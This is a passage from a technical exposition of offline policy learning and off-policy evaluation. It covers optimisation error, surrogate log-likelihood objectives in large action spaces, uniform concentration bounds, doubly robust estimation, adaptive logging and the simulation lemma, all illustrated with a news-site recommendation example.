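from any starting state. With γ = 0.99 the second term is 900 times ε_opt, and keeping it below 0.1 requires an ε_opt of about 0.0001.

The multiplier comes from the way the proof bounds the error on the chosen policy. A uniform bound over all policies would cover that error without any multiplier, but a straightforward one requires an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of states. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by controlling the model's error on one function, the optimal values in the empirical model. They then have to get from those values to the values of π̃, which differ from them by up to ε_opt in each state. At every step, the true and the estimated transition probabilities each average this difference over the possible next states, and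 the proof allows the two averages to be up to 2ε_opt apart. Adding up the discounted steps gives

2ε_opt·(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 2γ·ε_opt/(1−γ),

and the remaining steps of the proof raise the constant to 9.

The allowance of 2ε_opt per step is loose when the estimated transition probabilities are close to the true ones, because the two averages are then nearly equal. Yin and colleagues handle the same term in the finite-horizon problem, where the model's error multiplies ε_opt. If ε_opt is at most √H/S, this product is small enough to be absorbed into the statistical term. Apart from this term, ε_opt appears only in the middle term of the decomposition, with a coefficient of one. The factor of 1/(1−γ) therefore comes from one proof, and the true loss need not grow that fast.

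### Measuring the optimisation error

Computing v̂(π̃) is usually easy. The highest estimate, v̂(π̂), is harder to compute because it is what the search was trying to find. To bound ε_opt, though, the site only needs an upper bound U on v̂(π̂), since ε_opt is then at most U − v̂(π̃).

In a finite-horizon empirical model with no restrictions on the policy, a backward pass finds the maximum exactly. It starts at the last step, picks the best action in each state and records its value. It then moves back one step at a time, picking the action in each state with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later value. In the news example, it picks the match report at step 2 for both engaged and restless readers, then the election story at step 1. This finds the best of the eight deterministic policies without listing them, so ε_opt is zero. With 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, there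 are 5¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but the backward pass evaluates only 5,000 combinations of step, state and action.

A discounted process has no last step from which to compute values backwards, so *value iteration* starts with a guess for the value of each state and repeatedly applies the same update to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the initial guess is zero everywhere, the largest error after k sweeps is at most γᵏ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, it is below 0.01 after 66 sweeps.

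However, the site needs a policy, and acting greedily on slightly wrong values can magnify the error by a factor of up to 2γ/(1−γ), which is 18 here. Guaranteeing an ε_opt of 0.01 for the policy takes 93 sweeps. Because the error falls geometrically, even the large multiplier of Agarwal and colleagues adds only a manageable number of sweeps. With γ = 0.99, making ε_opt 900 times smaller takes 677 more sweeps.

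Neither method works as it stands if Π contains only policies of a certain form, because the choices in different states then depend on each other. Decision trees, for example, choose an action through a short series of yes-or-no questions about the context, and a single question affects the choices for many readers. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (Zhou, Athey and Wager, 2018) gives two exact methods for finding the tree with the highest doubly robust estimate. One is to write the problem as a mixed integer programme, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and solve it with a commercial solver. This works only for problems of limited size. If the solver stops early, it can normally still give an upper bound on the best estimate, and therefore a limit on ε_opt.

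Their other method is a search that uses the structure of trees to reduce the number of checks. With ten features and 100 possible cut-off points for each, there are 1,000 possible questions. A tree with two levels contains three questions, so there are a billion combinations. But for any first question, the best follow-up on one side doesn't depend on the follow-up on the other, so 1,000 × 2,000 = 2 million checks are enough. For larger problems, Zhou and colleagues limit the number of cut-off points. The search is still exact over the remaining trees, so ε_opt is zero for this smaller class, and any loss from leaving out trees is approximation error.

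Gradient methods, the usual choice for large parametric policies, provide no such upper bound. A gradient near zero may mean that the search has found the global maximum, or that it has stopped at a local maximum or on a plateau. Running several searches gives a partial check. If one finds a policy with an estimate 0.05 higher than another's, the search with the lower estimate has an ε_opt of at least 0.05, but both may be far below the global maximum.

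### When the search is the bottleneck

A common way to parametrise a policy is the *softmax*, which turns a score s(x, a) for each action into a probability:

π(a|x) = exp(s(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(s(x, b))

Gradient ascent adjusts the scores to raise the estimated value. *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making* (Chen, Gummadi and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can perform poorly even when the data contain the reward of every action. In the worst case, the expected reward has plateaus and exponentially many local maxima, even if the scores are linear in the parameters.

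Aouali and Sakhi (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, extended these results to estimators that reweight logged data and are linear in the policy's probabilities. They proved that the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions the policy can take, and that gradient ascent can remain on a plateau for a number of steps proportional to the number of those actions.

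The plateau example has a single context and K actions, one of which earns a reward of 1 while the rest earn nothing. The log is long enough for the estimates to be exact, so ε is zero and any loss is optimisation error. The estimated value of a policy is p, the probability it gives the good action. A search that starts with equal probabilities has p = 1/K. The gradient has length at most √2·p(1−p), which is tiny when p is tiny, so one step of gradient ascent with a step size of at most 1 can lower 1/p by no more than 4.5. With a million actions, the search therefore needs at least (1,000,000 − 10)/4.5 steps, or about 222,000, to raise p to one tenth. Until then, the policy's value is at least 0.9 below that of the best policy.

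Maximising log p removes the plateau and has the same maximiser. The slope of log p with respect to the good action's score is 1 − p, which is close to 1 at the start. About a dozen steps of size 1 bring p above one tenth.

In supervised classification, people want accurate classifiers but train them to maximise the log-likelihood of the correct labels. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues found that training on log-likelihood gave better expected accuracy on the training images than training on expected accuracy directly. Because both methods were trained and evaluated on the same images, the difference is clear evidence of optimisation error.

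They built a convex surrogate loss for logged decisions. Bringing this loss close to its minimum guarantees a nearly optimal value of a slightly smoothed expected reward. On advertising data from Criteo, the best objective in this family reached an estimated test reward of 55.1 ± 2.9 (in units of 10⁻⁴), compared with 51.7 ± 1.4 for maximising the reweighted estimate directly and 53.6 for the logging policy. The advantage over the logging policy is well within the margin of error.

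Aouali and Sakhi tested the effect with many more actions, using three collections of user histories:

| Dataset | Logged samples | Actions | Samples per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | about 133,000 | 60,000 | 2.2 |
| Twitch | 400,000 | 200,000 | 2.0 |
| GoodReads | 400,000 | 1 million | 0.4 |

They used half of each user's history as the context. A simulated logging policy recommended one of the 100 items that best matched that half, and the reward was 1 if the item appeared in the hidden half. They then trained softmax policies on two kinds of objective. The first kind consisted of inverse propensity weighting, the doubly robust estimator and several refinements for large action spaces. The second was a *weighted log-likelihood*,

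(1/n) Σᵢ g(rᵢ, μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)) · log π(aᵢ|xᵢ),

where the weight g is larger for logged actions that earned more reward. If the scores are linear in the parameters, this function is concave, so it has no local maxima below the highest one.

With the reweighting objectives, small changes in batch size or learning-rate schedule could make performance collapse. Weighted log-likelihood reached a high validation reward in every configuration and produced the best policies on all three datasets. Its results also varied about ten times less across random seeds. The advantage was smaller with fewer actions. When Aouali and Sakhi cut MovieLens down to 500 actions or fewer, clipped inverse propensity weighting, which limits the largest weights, learned faster at first, although weighted log-likelihood still did better in the end. Adding a penalty for moving away from the logging policy μ did not fix the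 problem with the reweighting objectives, because a penalty strong enough to make the objective concave also kept the policy too close to μ.

These comparisons change the objective as well as the difficulty of the search. Comparing OffCEM with POTEC comes closer to isolating the effect of the search. OffCEM sorts actions into clusters, applies importance weights to whole clusters and uses a reward model to distinguish between the actions within a cluster. It still trains a softmax over all actions, up to a million of them. POTEC maximises the same estimate, but it uses the reward model to pick the action within each cluster and learns only which of 2,000 clusters to choose. Aouali and Sakhi proved that the two methods have the same maximiser in expectation if the form of the policy is unrestricted. POTEC still did consistently better, and they attribute the whole difference to optimisation.

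They found the same pattern for plain inverse propensity weighting. Its estimate assigns zero reward to actions that the logging policy μ never takes, so with non-negative rewards a policy cannot raise its estimate by choosing them. Restricting the softmax to the 100 items that μ could have recommended therefore leaves the highest possible estimate unchanged. The unrestricted version was unstable in training, while the restricted one reached high rewards with every batch size and schedule. In both comparisons, however, the more successful version also searched a smaller class of policies. That can reduce statistical error too, so optimisation may not explain the entire gain.

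### Poor estimates and good policies

The weighted log-likelihood objectives were very poor estimates of policy value, with mean squared errors too large to fit on the same chart as the others. Even among the reweighting methods, lower error did not reliably lead to better policies. Aouali and Sakhi conclude that in large action spaces a stable optimisation landscape matters more than statistical accuracy.

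This is consistent with the bound of 2ε + ε_opt. If an estimator is accurate but hard to maximise, ε is small and ε_opt is large, so the search may return a poor policy.

Mean squared error also differs from ε. Suppose one estimator is exact for 999 policies and 0.5 too high for one more, while another is 0.1 too high for all 1,000. The first has a mean squared error across the policies of 0.00025 and the second 0.01, 40 times as large. But the first has a uniform error of 0.5, and maximising it may well select the overrated policy. The second has a uniform error of 0.1 and ranks the policies perfectly, because its error is the same for all of them. A log-likelihood fails as an estimate of value mainly because it is on the wrong scale. The logarithm of a probability of one in a million is −13.8, while the values in these experiments lie between 0 and 1.

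The decomposition also does not require the site to train on v̂. Let v̂ be the inverse propensity estimate and let π̃ be a policy trained on weighted log-likelihood. Then ε_opt is the gap between the inverse propensity estimate of π̃ and the highest one in the class. This gap can be smaller than the gap for a policy trained by gradient ascent on the inverse propensity estimate itself, just as log-likelihood training gave better training accuracy on MNIST.

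The objectives also have different maximisers, so maximising the easier one may give a poor policy. The simplest weighted log-likelihood uses the reward as the weight. With unlimited data and no restriction on the policy, its maximiser chooses each action with probability proportional to r(x, a)·μ(a|x). Suppose 90 per cent of readers click on one article, which μ showed 10 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent click on another, which μ showed 90 per cent of the time. The products are 0.09 and 0.27, so the maximiser shows the better article only a quarter of the time. Its value is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45, half the value of always showing the better article. Here ε_opt would be large even though the search had fully maximised the weighted log-likelihood.

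Dividing the reward by the logging probability corrects this. Aouali and Sakhi use a clipped version in which the divisor never falls below a threshold τ. If τ is below 0.1 in the example, the maximiser shows the better article with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. A site that always picks the most probable action then shows the better article every time. They prove that this greedy rule is the same, in expectation, as the maximiser of clipped inverse propensity weighting with the same threshold. The log-likelihood version is therefore an easier way to reach the same decisions, and in the experiments its greedy policies consistently beat those from clipped reweighting.

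We cannot tell from validation rewards how much of this advantage comes from a smaller ε_opt. GoodReads had fewer logged samples than actions, so ε was probably also large. In such a rich class, the policy with the highest inverse propensity estimate may do little more than memorise past clicks, and a perfect search would find that policy. Log-likelihood training may have helped partly by keeping the search away from such policies.

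Estimation still matters with many actions. The doctoral thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026), which includes the work with Sakhi, also develops a direct method that shares information across related actions. Its advantage over standard direct methods grows with the number of actions. A direct method picks the action with the highest predicted reward in each context. This involves no difficult search, so the advantage must come from better predictions.

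A weighted log-likelihood does not estimate how well the site's final policy will perform, and Aouali and Sakhi warn against using it to choose between policies. The site can still train several policies with it, then rank them by inverse propensity weighting on held-out visits. If the list is short, the site can compare every score directly, so ε_opt relative to that list is zero.

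## Proving uniform bounds for one-step decisions

For one-step decisions, the usual way to obtain ε is to bound the error for a single policy and then extend that bound to the whole class. For example, a log might contain 100,000 visits with rewards between 0 and 1, collected by a logging policy μ that shows every article with probability at least 0.1. We use inverse propensity weighting to estimate the value of each of the 1,000 policies in the class Π.

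### The proof for a finite class

Fix one policy π before looking at the log. Its estimate is the average of n propensity-weighted rewards Zᵢ, one per visit. The weight is at most 1/0.1 = 10, so every Zᵢ lies between 0 and b = 10. The visits are independent and each Zᵢ has mean v(π), so Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|v̂(π) − v(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²/b²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε yields the pointwise bound b·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). With δ = 0.05 this is 0.043.

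To cover K policies, the proof uses the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the bound for each policy fails with probability at most δ/K, then all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The events need not be independent, which is essential here because all the estimates come from the same log. Replacing δ by δ/K gives

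ε = b·√(log(2K/δ)/(2n)),

the formula behind the earlier table for held-out candidates. For 1,000 policies it gives 0.073. Each policy now has a failure allowance of 0.00005 instead of 0.05, but the probability in Hoeffding's inequality falls exponentially in ε², so an ε 1.7 times as large is enough.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of Zᵢ. A quantity between 0 and 10 can have a variance of 25, if it equals 0 half the time and 10 the other half. Propensity-weighted rewards cannot vary that much, because the weights average 1 and a weight of 10 is therefore rare. The mean of Zᵢ² is at most 10 times the mean weight, so the variance V is at most 10. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account:

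ε = √(2V·log(2K/δ)/n) + 2b·log(2K/δ)/(3n)

The first term is Hoeffding's bound with V in place of 25. For 1,000 policies, the first term is 0.0460 and the second adds 0.0007.

| Inequality | One policy | 1,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.043 | 0.073 |
| Bernstein, V = 10 | 0.027 | 0.047 |

By the 2ε argument, with 95 per cent confidence, the policy with the highest estimated value among the 1,000 has a true value at most 0.094 below that of the best policy. Low click rates tighten the bound further. Rewards are at most 1, so the mean of Zᵢ² is at most 10·v(π). If the site's operators know that no policy in Π earns more than one click in ten visits on average, V is at most 1 and ε falls to 0.015.

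### Classes with infinitely many policies

The union bound is useless for an infinite class, and even simple classes can be infinite. For example, one class contains every policy that shows the election story to readers who have been away for at least c hours and the match report to everyone else. There is one policy for every c, but on a log of 100,000 readers these policies produce at most 100,001 different patterns of choices.

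The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how varied such patterns can be when there are two actions. A class *shatters* a set of contexts if its policies produce every possible assignment of actions to them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Suppose one reader has been away for an hour and another for five. The cut-off policies can show both readers the same article, or the match report to the first and the election story to the second. They cannot do the reverse, so they shatter one reader but not two, and their VC dimension is 1. Adding the reversed rules, which show the election story to readers with short absences, raises it to 2. The larger class still cannot shatter three readers, because no single cut-off separates the middle one from both of the others.

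If the VC dimension is d, the growth function m(r) equals 2ʳ for r up to d and is at most (er/d)ᵈ beyond that. The polynomial case in Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem is therefore the case where the VC dimension is finite.

With more than two actions, the corresponding measure is the *Natarajan dimension*. A class shatters a set of contexts if each context can be given a pair of different actions so that the class's policies produce every combination that takes one action from each pair. Suppose the site uses two cut-offs, showing the match report after short absences, the election story after medium ones and a science story after long ones. If the one-hour reader's pair is the match report and the election story, and the five-hour reader's pair is the election story and the science story, suitable cut-offs produce all four combinations. The class therefore shatters these two readers, although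 it can never show the science story to the first and the match report to the second. It cannot shatter three readers, because that would take a fourth article, so its Natarajan dimension is 2. With only two actions, the Natarajan and VC dimensions are equal.

Without some restriction on Π, learning may be impossible. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews a 2009 result by Stoye for two actions and continuously varying contexts. If nothing limits how the best action changes from one context to the next, the rule with the smallest worst-case loss ignores the data and tosses a coin for everyone.

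### Symmetrisation and Rademacher complexity

Having finitely many patterns is not enough to apply the union bound. The patterns depend on which readers appear in the log, so the policies that represent them are not fixed in advance. *Symmetrisation* solves this problem by introducing an imaginary second log.

Let v̂′(π) be the estimate from another n visits, drawn in the same way as the first n. The average of v̂′(π) over all such logs is v(π), so the expected largest gap between v̂ and v is at most the expected largest gap between v̂ and v̂′.

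Now pair visit i in one log with visit i in the other. Swapping the two leaves all probabilities unchanged but reverses the sign of Zᵢ − Zᵢ′. One can therefore toss a fair coin for each pair, record the result as ξᵢ = +1 or −1, and multiply the difference by ξᵢ without changing the expectation. Splitting the sum into its two logs, which have the same distribution, gives

E[max |v̂(π) − v(π)|] ≤ 2·E[max |(1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ·Zᵢ(π)|],

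where both maxima run over Π. The expectation on the right is the *Rademacher complexity*. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, describe it as a measure of how much a class can overfit to random coin flips.

For a single policy, the signed terms largely cancel and their average shrinks as 1/√n. They do not cancel this way for the class of all lookup tables. In the earlier memorised-clicks example, μ picked between two articles with equal probability and a tenth of visits ended in a click. One table in the class picks the logged article at every clicked visit where the coin shows +1, and the other article where it shows −1. Half the clicks then count, each with weight 2, so this table's average is about 0.1 however long the log is. The memorising policy's estimate exceeded its true value by the same amount.

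For the cut-off policies, the coins make a union bound possible. When the log is held fixed and only the coins are random, policies that make the same choices on the log have identical sums, so the bound has to cover at most 100,001 sums. If the average of Zᵢ² stays near its limit of 10, the complexity is at most about 0.05, and the expected largest error is at most twice that, or about 0.10. Changing one visit moves the largest error by at most 10/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality it exceeds its expected value by no more than 0.039 with 95 per cent probability. Adding the two gives an ε of about 0.14 for infinitely many policies, roughly twice the figure Hoeffding's inequality gives for 1,000 policies.

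Counting patterns in this way adds a factor of √(log n) to the error. *Chaining* removes it by approximating each policy in stages. Two policies are close if they disagree on few contexts. A few policies roughly approximate every policy in Π, and each refinement needs more policies but changes fewer choices. The union bound therefore covers many sums only when the changes are small. Adding up the stages gives the *entropy integral* κ(Π), which is at most 2.5 times the square root of the VC dimension when there are two actions. The error is then of order √(VC/n). Zhou and colleagues point out that Swaminathan and Joachims's bound still contains the logarithm, whose square root is 3.4 for 100,000 visits.

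### Guarantees for the empirically best policy

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, applied this theory to the assignment of treatments such as job training. Their method, *empirical welfare maximisation*, is empirical risk minimisation with inverse propensity weighting and two actions. They assume that the recorded context accounts for any link between the logged action and the possible outcomes, that rewards lie in a range of width M, and that both actions always have a logging probability of at least q. The class has a finite VC dimension. When the logging probabilities are known, the expected loss relative to the best policy in Π is at most

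C·(M/q)·√(VC/n),

where C is a universal constant. For n of at least 16 times the VC dimension, they also proved that every method has an expected loss of at least 0.03·M·√(VC/n) on some problem that meets these conditions. Both bounds halve when the log becomes four times as long, so no method can have a faster worst-case rate. But their sizes are far apart. With M = 1, q = 0.1, a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 visits, the upper bound is 0.1·C and the lower bound is 0.0003.

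In *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2021), Athey and Wager dropped the requirement that the logging probabilities be known. They maximise a doubly robust estimate and replace M/q with the standard deviation √S*, where S* is essentially the variance of one visit's contribution when evaluating the best policy. This standard deviation can be far smaller than the worst case allowed by M and q. They also proved a lower bound of the same order for problems in which the difference between the two actions shrinks as 1/√n. Faster rates are possible when the difference is smaller, because a wrong choice then loses almost no value, or when it is larger, because less data is needed to identify the better action.

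Zhou and colleagues extended the approach to any finite number of actions. They bounded the errors in the differences between policies directly, so the loss is at most η rather than 2ε. The relevant variance is V*, the largest mean squared difference between two policies' contributions on a single visit.

| | Kitagawa and Tetenov | Athey and Wager | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Two | Two | Any finite number |
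| Logging probabilities | Known | Estimated | Estimated |
| Estimator | Inverse propensity | Doubly robust | Doubly robust |
| Order of the loss | (M/q)·√(VC/n) | √(S*·VC/n) | κ(Π)·√(V*/n) |
| Type of guarantee | Average loss, any n | Average loss, large n | High probability, large n |

For decision trees, the entropy integral grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions. With ten context features, going from two actions to a thousand raises the complexity bound for two-level trees by less than 50%. Adding actions loosens the error bound more through V*. With a thousand actions, at least one has a logging probability of 0.001 or less, and the variance of its weighted reward can be a thousand times that of the unweighted reward.

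These theorems establish rates, and their constants are too large to give a site a usable ε. Zhou and colleagues' bound for 95 per cent confidence is

(54.4·√2·κ(Π) + 435.2 + 2.7)·√(V*/n).

For the cut-off policies, with V* = 1 and 100,000 visits, the bound is about 2, which is too large to be useful because no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 40 million visits. Zhou and colleagues note that the constants could be tightened. For a short list of policies, the elementary union bound is much more informative.

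All three guarantees take Π as given. Opocher reports that Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan showed in 2021 how to choose it from the data. They start with a nested sequence of increasingly complex classes and pick the policy with the highest estimate after subtracting a penalty for complexity. With K classes, choosing among them adds a term of order √(log K/n) to the bound for the class that contains the best policy. Opocher also describes two recent extensions to logs with unknown logging probabilities. Fang, Xi and Xie (2025) allow several actions, while Ponomarev and Shi (2026) consider two actions and prove finite-sample upper and lower bounds that match up to constants.

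### When the logging probabilities are estimated

A site may have lost the record of its logging probabilities, and doctors don't record the probabilities of their treatment choices. In either case, μ can be estimated from the log and the estimate μ̂ used in the propensity weights. However, flexible estimates of μ often converge slowly, and their error carries over into v̂. If the typical error in μ̂ shrinks as n^(−1/4), so does the bound on the learned policy's loss. For 100,000 visits, n^(−1/4) is 0.056, while 1/√n is 0.003.

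The doubly robust estimator multiplies two errors instead. For a reader with context x and a policy that chooses article a, its average error is

(r̂ − r)·(1 − μ/μ̂),

where r is the true click probability and r̂ the model's prediction. Suppose that r and μ are both 0.50 and that the site estimates both at 0.55. The direct method is off by 0.05 and inverse propensity weighting by 0.045, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.0045. If each error shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than 1/√n and becomes negligible next to the ordinary sampling error.

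This has to hold for every policy in Π at once. A policy only determines which of these products enter its estimate, so their average size over all articles and readers limits the bias for the whole class. The two remaining error terms are the error in r̂ multiplied by the randomness of the logged action, and the error in μ̂ multiplied by the randomness of the reward. Both average to zero if the visit was not used to fit r̂ or μ̂.

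*Cross-fitting* ensures this. The analyst divides the log into, say, ten parts and scores the visits in each part with models fitted on the other nine. Every visit contributes to the final estimate, but none is scored by a model fitted on its own reward. Athey and Wager proved that, with cross-fitting, replacing the true r and μ by estimates changes v̂ by an amount of smaller order than 1/√n for all policies simultaneously, as long as the VC dimension does not grow too fast. They consider it far from obvious that other estimators that are efficient for a single policy would have this property.

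The requirement on the models is harder to meet than Zhou and colleagues suggest. They call it unrestrictive because a smaller error in one model can make up for a larger error in the other. But by the standard rates they quote, if the context has ten continuous features, both functions need about six bounded derivatives unless they have some simpler structure.

Athey and Wager tried the method on 19,170 people from a randomised trial of GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme. The probability of admission varied by county, from 0.50 to 0.86. They pooled the data without the county labels, which turned the trial into an observational study with unknown logging probabilities. They set the programme's cost at $140 of quarterly income, close to its average benefit, so that a policy could gain only by choosing the right people. When they checked the results using the county labels, the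 two-level tree learned from doubly robust scores gained $81 ± 28 per quarter over random assignment, and the tree learned from inverse propensity weighting gained $55 ± 28. The theory predicts this order, but the difference is within the margin of error.

### Evaluation without sample splitting

A drawback of cross-fitting is that each model is fitted on only part of the log. But fitting and scoring on the same visits can badly distort the estimate, even when the logging probabilities are known. Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026) give a simple example in *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction*. Every reward is 1, the target policy is μ itself, the number of context features grows in proportion to the number of visits, and the reward model takes a single step of gradient descent. With two actions, two visits per feature and a step size of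 0.1, the doubly robust estimate converges to 0.95 instead of 1. The model's prediction for each visit depends partly on that visit's own reward, and in this setting the dependence does not fade as the log grows.

They calculate this contribution from the training history and remove it. In simulations with 2,048 features and 4,096 visits, the correction cut the bias from 0.0149 to 0.0006. The root mean squared error was 0.0183, against 0.0185 for ten-fold cross-fitting, and the computation was much faster.

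Jain and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is consistent uniformly over a fixed, finite set of points at which training might stop. The target policy must be chosen independently of the log, so the result does not justify maximising the corrected estimate over Π. The proof also assumes normally distributed contexts and a logging policy that does not depend on the context.

### Logs from a policy that adapts

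Many sites update their logging policy as clicks come in, and the proofs above then fail. The probability of showing an article at visit t depends on earlier rewards, so the visits are no longer independent. Symmetrisation also fails, because swapping an early visit for its imaginary twin would change the probabilities at all later visits.

*Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhan, Ren et al., 2021) relies on a weaker property. If the reward model for visit t uses only earlier visits, the doubly robust score is still correct on average given the past. The errors then form a *martingale difference sequence*, meaning each has mean zero given the past, and concentration inequalities exist for such sequences. To cover a whole class, the paper uses a version of Rademacher complexity on a tree, where each coin flip determines which branch the later data come from.

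Shrinking probabilities are a further difficulty. An adaptive policy shows apparently poor articles less and less, and the few late visits on which it does show them get enormous weights. Let g_t be a lower limit on the logging probabilities at visit t. Zhan and colleagues give visit t an extra weight proportional to g_t, the same for all policies, and prove that the expected loss is at most of order

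κ(Π) / √(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T),

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for every method, with the Natarajan dimension in place of κ(Π)². If g_t is a constant g, the bound is proportional to 1/√g, whereas Kitagawa and Tetenov's upper bound is proportional to 1/q. This is the same kind of gain as in moving from Hoeffding's inequality to Bernstein's.

The extra weights can greatly reduce the error. Suppose the limit g_t is 0.5 for the first 10,000 visits and 0.01 for the next 90,000. With rewards of at most 1, the worst-case standard error for a fixed policy under plain inverse propensity weighting is about 0.030 if all visits count equally. Discarding the last 90,000 visits lowers it to 0.014, and weighting all visits by g_t lowers it to 0.013. When the analyst does not know g_t, Zhan and colleagues recommend equal weights, which still achieve the best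 possible rate if g_t declines smoothly as a power of t, more slowly than 1/t.

If g_t falls as 1/√t, the sum for 100,000 visits is about 630. A fixed logging policy with a minimum probability of 0.1 would reach the same sum after 6,300 visits. With the 1/√t decay, the loss bound shrinks only as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. If g_t falls faster than 1/t, say as 1/t², the sum stays finite and no method can guarantee a near-optimal policy, however long the log. These are worst cases, in which the adaptive policy has neglected good actions. Zhan and colleagues consider such neglect a real risk, because many adaptive policies rely on a simple reward model that may be wrong.

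Independence also fails when readers influence each other, for example by sharing articles. Opocher reports that Viviano (2024) extended empirical welfare maximisation to networks in which a person's outcome depends on their neighbours' treatments. If nobody has more than N neighbours, the bound on the loss grows as N^(3/2)·√(log N). Raising N from 4 to 16 therefore makes the bound about eleven times as large, before accounting for how rare some combinations of treatments among neighbours are.

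## Proving uniform bounds for multi-step decisions with finitely many states

In a multi-step problem, an error in one transition probability affects all later steps. Suppose a session on the news site lasts ten steps. After the first article, a reader becomes either engaged or restless and stays that way, clicking at each later step with probability 0.75 if engaged and 0.25 if restless. Opening with the election story leaves 80 per cent of readers engaged on average, but 90 per cent in the log. The plug-in estimate is therefore too high by 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.05 clicks at each of the nine remaining steps, or 0.45 clicks per session. If readers became engaged or restless only after step 6, the same error would affect four steps and add 0.2 clicks.

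The plug-in estimator treats its estimated probabilities as exact. Planning with these estimates is the "certainty-equivalence" method of Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*. Each of the H steps can introduce a new error, and each error can distort up to H later rewards, so in the worst case the total error grows as H². Every policy's estimate comes from the same empirical model, so bounding the model's errors bounds the estimation error for all policies at once.

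### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, studied a learner that explores an unknown process. Earlier guarantees for general Markov decision processes were asymptotic and did not bound the number of actions the learner needed. Kearns and Singh proved a bound polynomial in the number of states and the horizon. Their *simulation lemma* relates the accuracy of a learned model to the accuracy of the policy values computed from it. The derivation below covers episodes of H steps and follows an appendix by Yin and colleagues.

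Fix a policy π and let Vₜ(s) be the expected reward from step t to the end of the episode, starting in state s. Let V̂ₜ(s) be the same quantity in the empirical model, and assume for now that the mean rewards are known. If π takes action a in state s at step t, then

V̂ₜ(s) − Vₜ(s) = Σ [P̂ₜ(s′|s, a) − Pₜ(s′|s, a)] · V̂ₜ₊₁(s′) + Σ Pₜ(s′|s, a) · [V̂ₜ₊₁(s′) − Vₜ₊₁(s′)],

where both sums run over the next state s′. The first sum is the new error from step t. Let ε_P be the largest value of Σ |P̂ₜ(s′|s, a) − Pₜ(s′|s, a)| over all steps, states and actions. No V̂ₜ₊₁(s′) exceeds H, so the first sum is at most H·ε_P. The second sum is an average of the errors at step t + 1 and cannot exceed the largest of them. Each step therefore adds at most H·ε_P, and over H steps

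|v̂(π) − v(π)| ≤ H²·ε_P.

The right-hand side does not depend on π, so this is a uniform bound.

With N visits to a state-action pair, each estimated transition probability is typically within about 1/√N of the true one. There are S possible next states, so ε_P is at most about S/√N. The rarest pair has about n·d_m visits, which makes the uniform error at most about H²S/√(n·d_m). Reducing this to ε takes

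n ≈ H⁴S²/(d_m·ε²)

episodes, apart from constants and logarithms.

The bound is loose. In the two-step version of the news example, the same error in the first transition makes the estimate 0.05 too high. The errors in the transition probabilities total 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so if the rest of the model is exact, the lemma gives a bound of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The bound allows for a loss of up to two clicks from every misplaced reader, but an engaged reader is expected to click only half a time more than a restless one. It also adds the errors from different steps as if they all had the same sign.

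### Pairs with too few visits

The sharper analysis by Yin and colleagues keeps the signs of the errors so that positive and negative errors can cancel. This requires errors that average to zero, but the plug-in estimator is biased when a state-action pair is missing from the logged data.

Such gaps are unlikely in a long log. If the logging policy reaches a pair with probability d, the pair gets fewer than half of its expected n·d visits with probability at most e^(−nd/8). There are at most HSA combinations of step, state and action. By the union bound, all those that μ can reach get at least half of their expected visits with probability 1 − δ if

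n ≥ 8·log(HSA/δ)/d_m.

With 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions, d_m = 1/80 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 6,200 episodes.

For the remaining logs, Yin and colleagues define a "fictitious" estimator. Wherever a pair has fewer than half of its expected visits, they replace its estimated reward and transition probabilities with the true ones. Nobody could compute this estimator without knowing the process, but the proof only requires that it exist. It is unbiased, and it equals the plug-in estimator whenever all the counts are large enough. Because the counts depend only on the log, this equality then holds for every policy. A bound for the fictitious estimator therefore also holds for the plug-in estimator, with δ added to the failure probability.

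Errors in the estimated rewards are easier to handle. Each average reward is within about √(log(HSA/δ)/(n·d_m)) of its true mean, and an episode adds up H of them, so reward errors contribute at most H times this amount for any policy. This contribution is small compared with the uniform bounds on the transition errors.

### Splitting the error by step

The derivation of the simulation lemma paired the error in the transition probabilities with the estimated value V̂ₜ₊₁. One can pair it with the true value Vₜ₊₁ instead and average the later errors using the estimated probabilities. If every episode starts in the same state, this gives the exact formula

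v̂(π) − v(π) = Σₜ Σₛ Σₐ d̂ₜ(s, a) · Σ [P̂ₜ(s′|s, a) − Pₜ(s′|s, a)] · Vₜ₊₁(s′),

where the inner sum again runs over s′. (If the starting state varies, there is one more term for the error in its estimated distribution.) Here d̂ₜ(s, a) is the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step t of the empirical model. This is the *roll-in distribution*, and it depends only on the policy's choices up to step t. The value Vₜ₊₁ depends only on its choices after step t. In the two-step example the formula gives 1 × (0.1 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.25) = 0.05, which is exactly the error.

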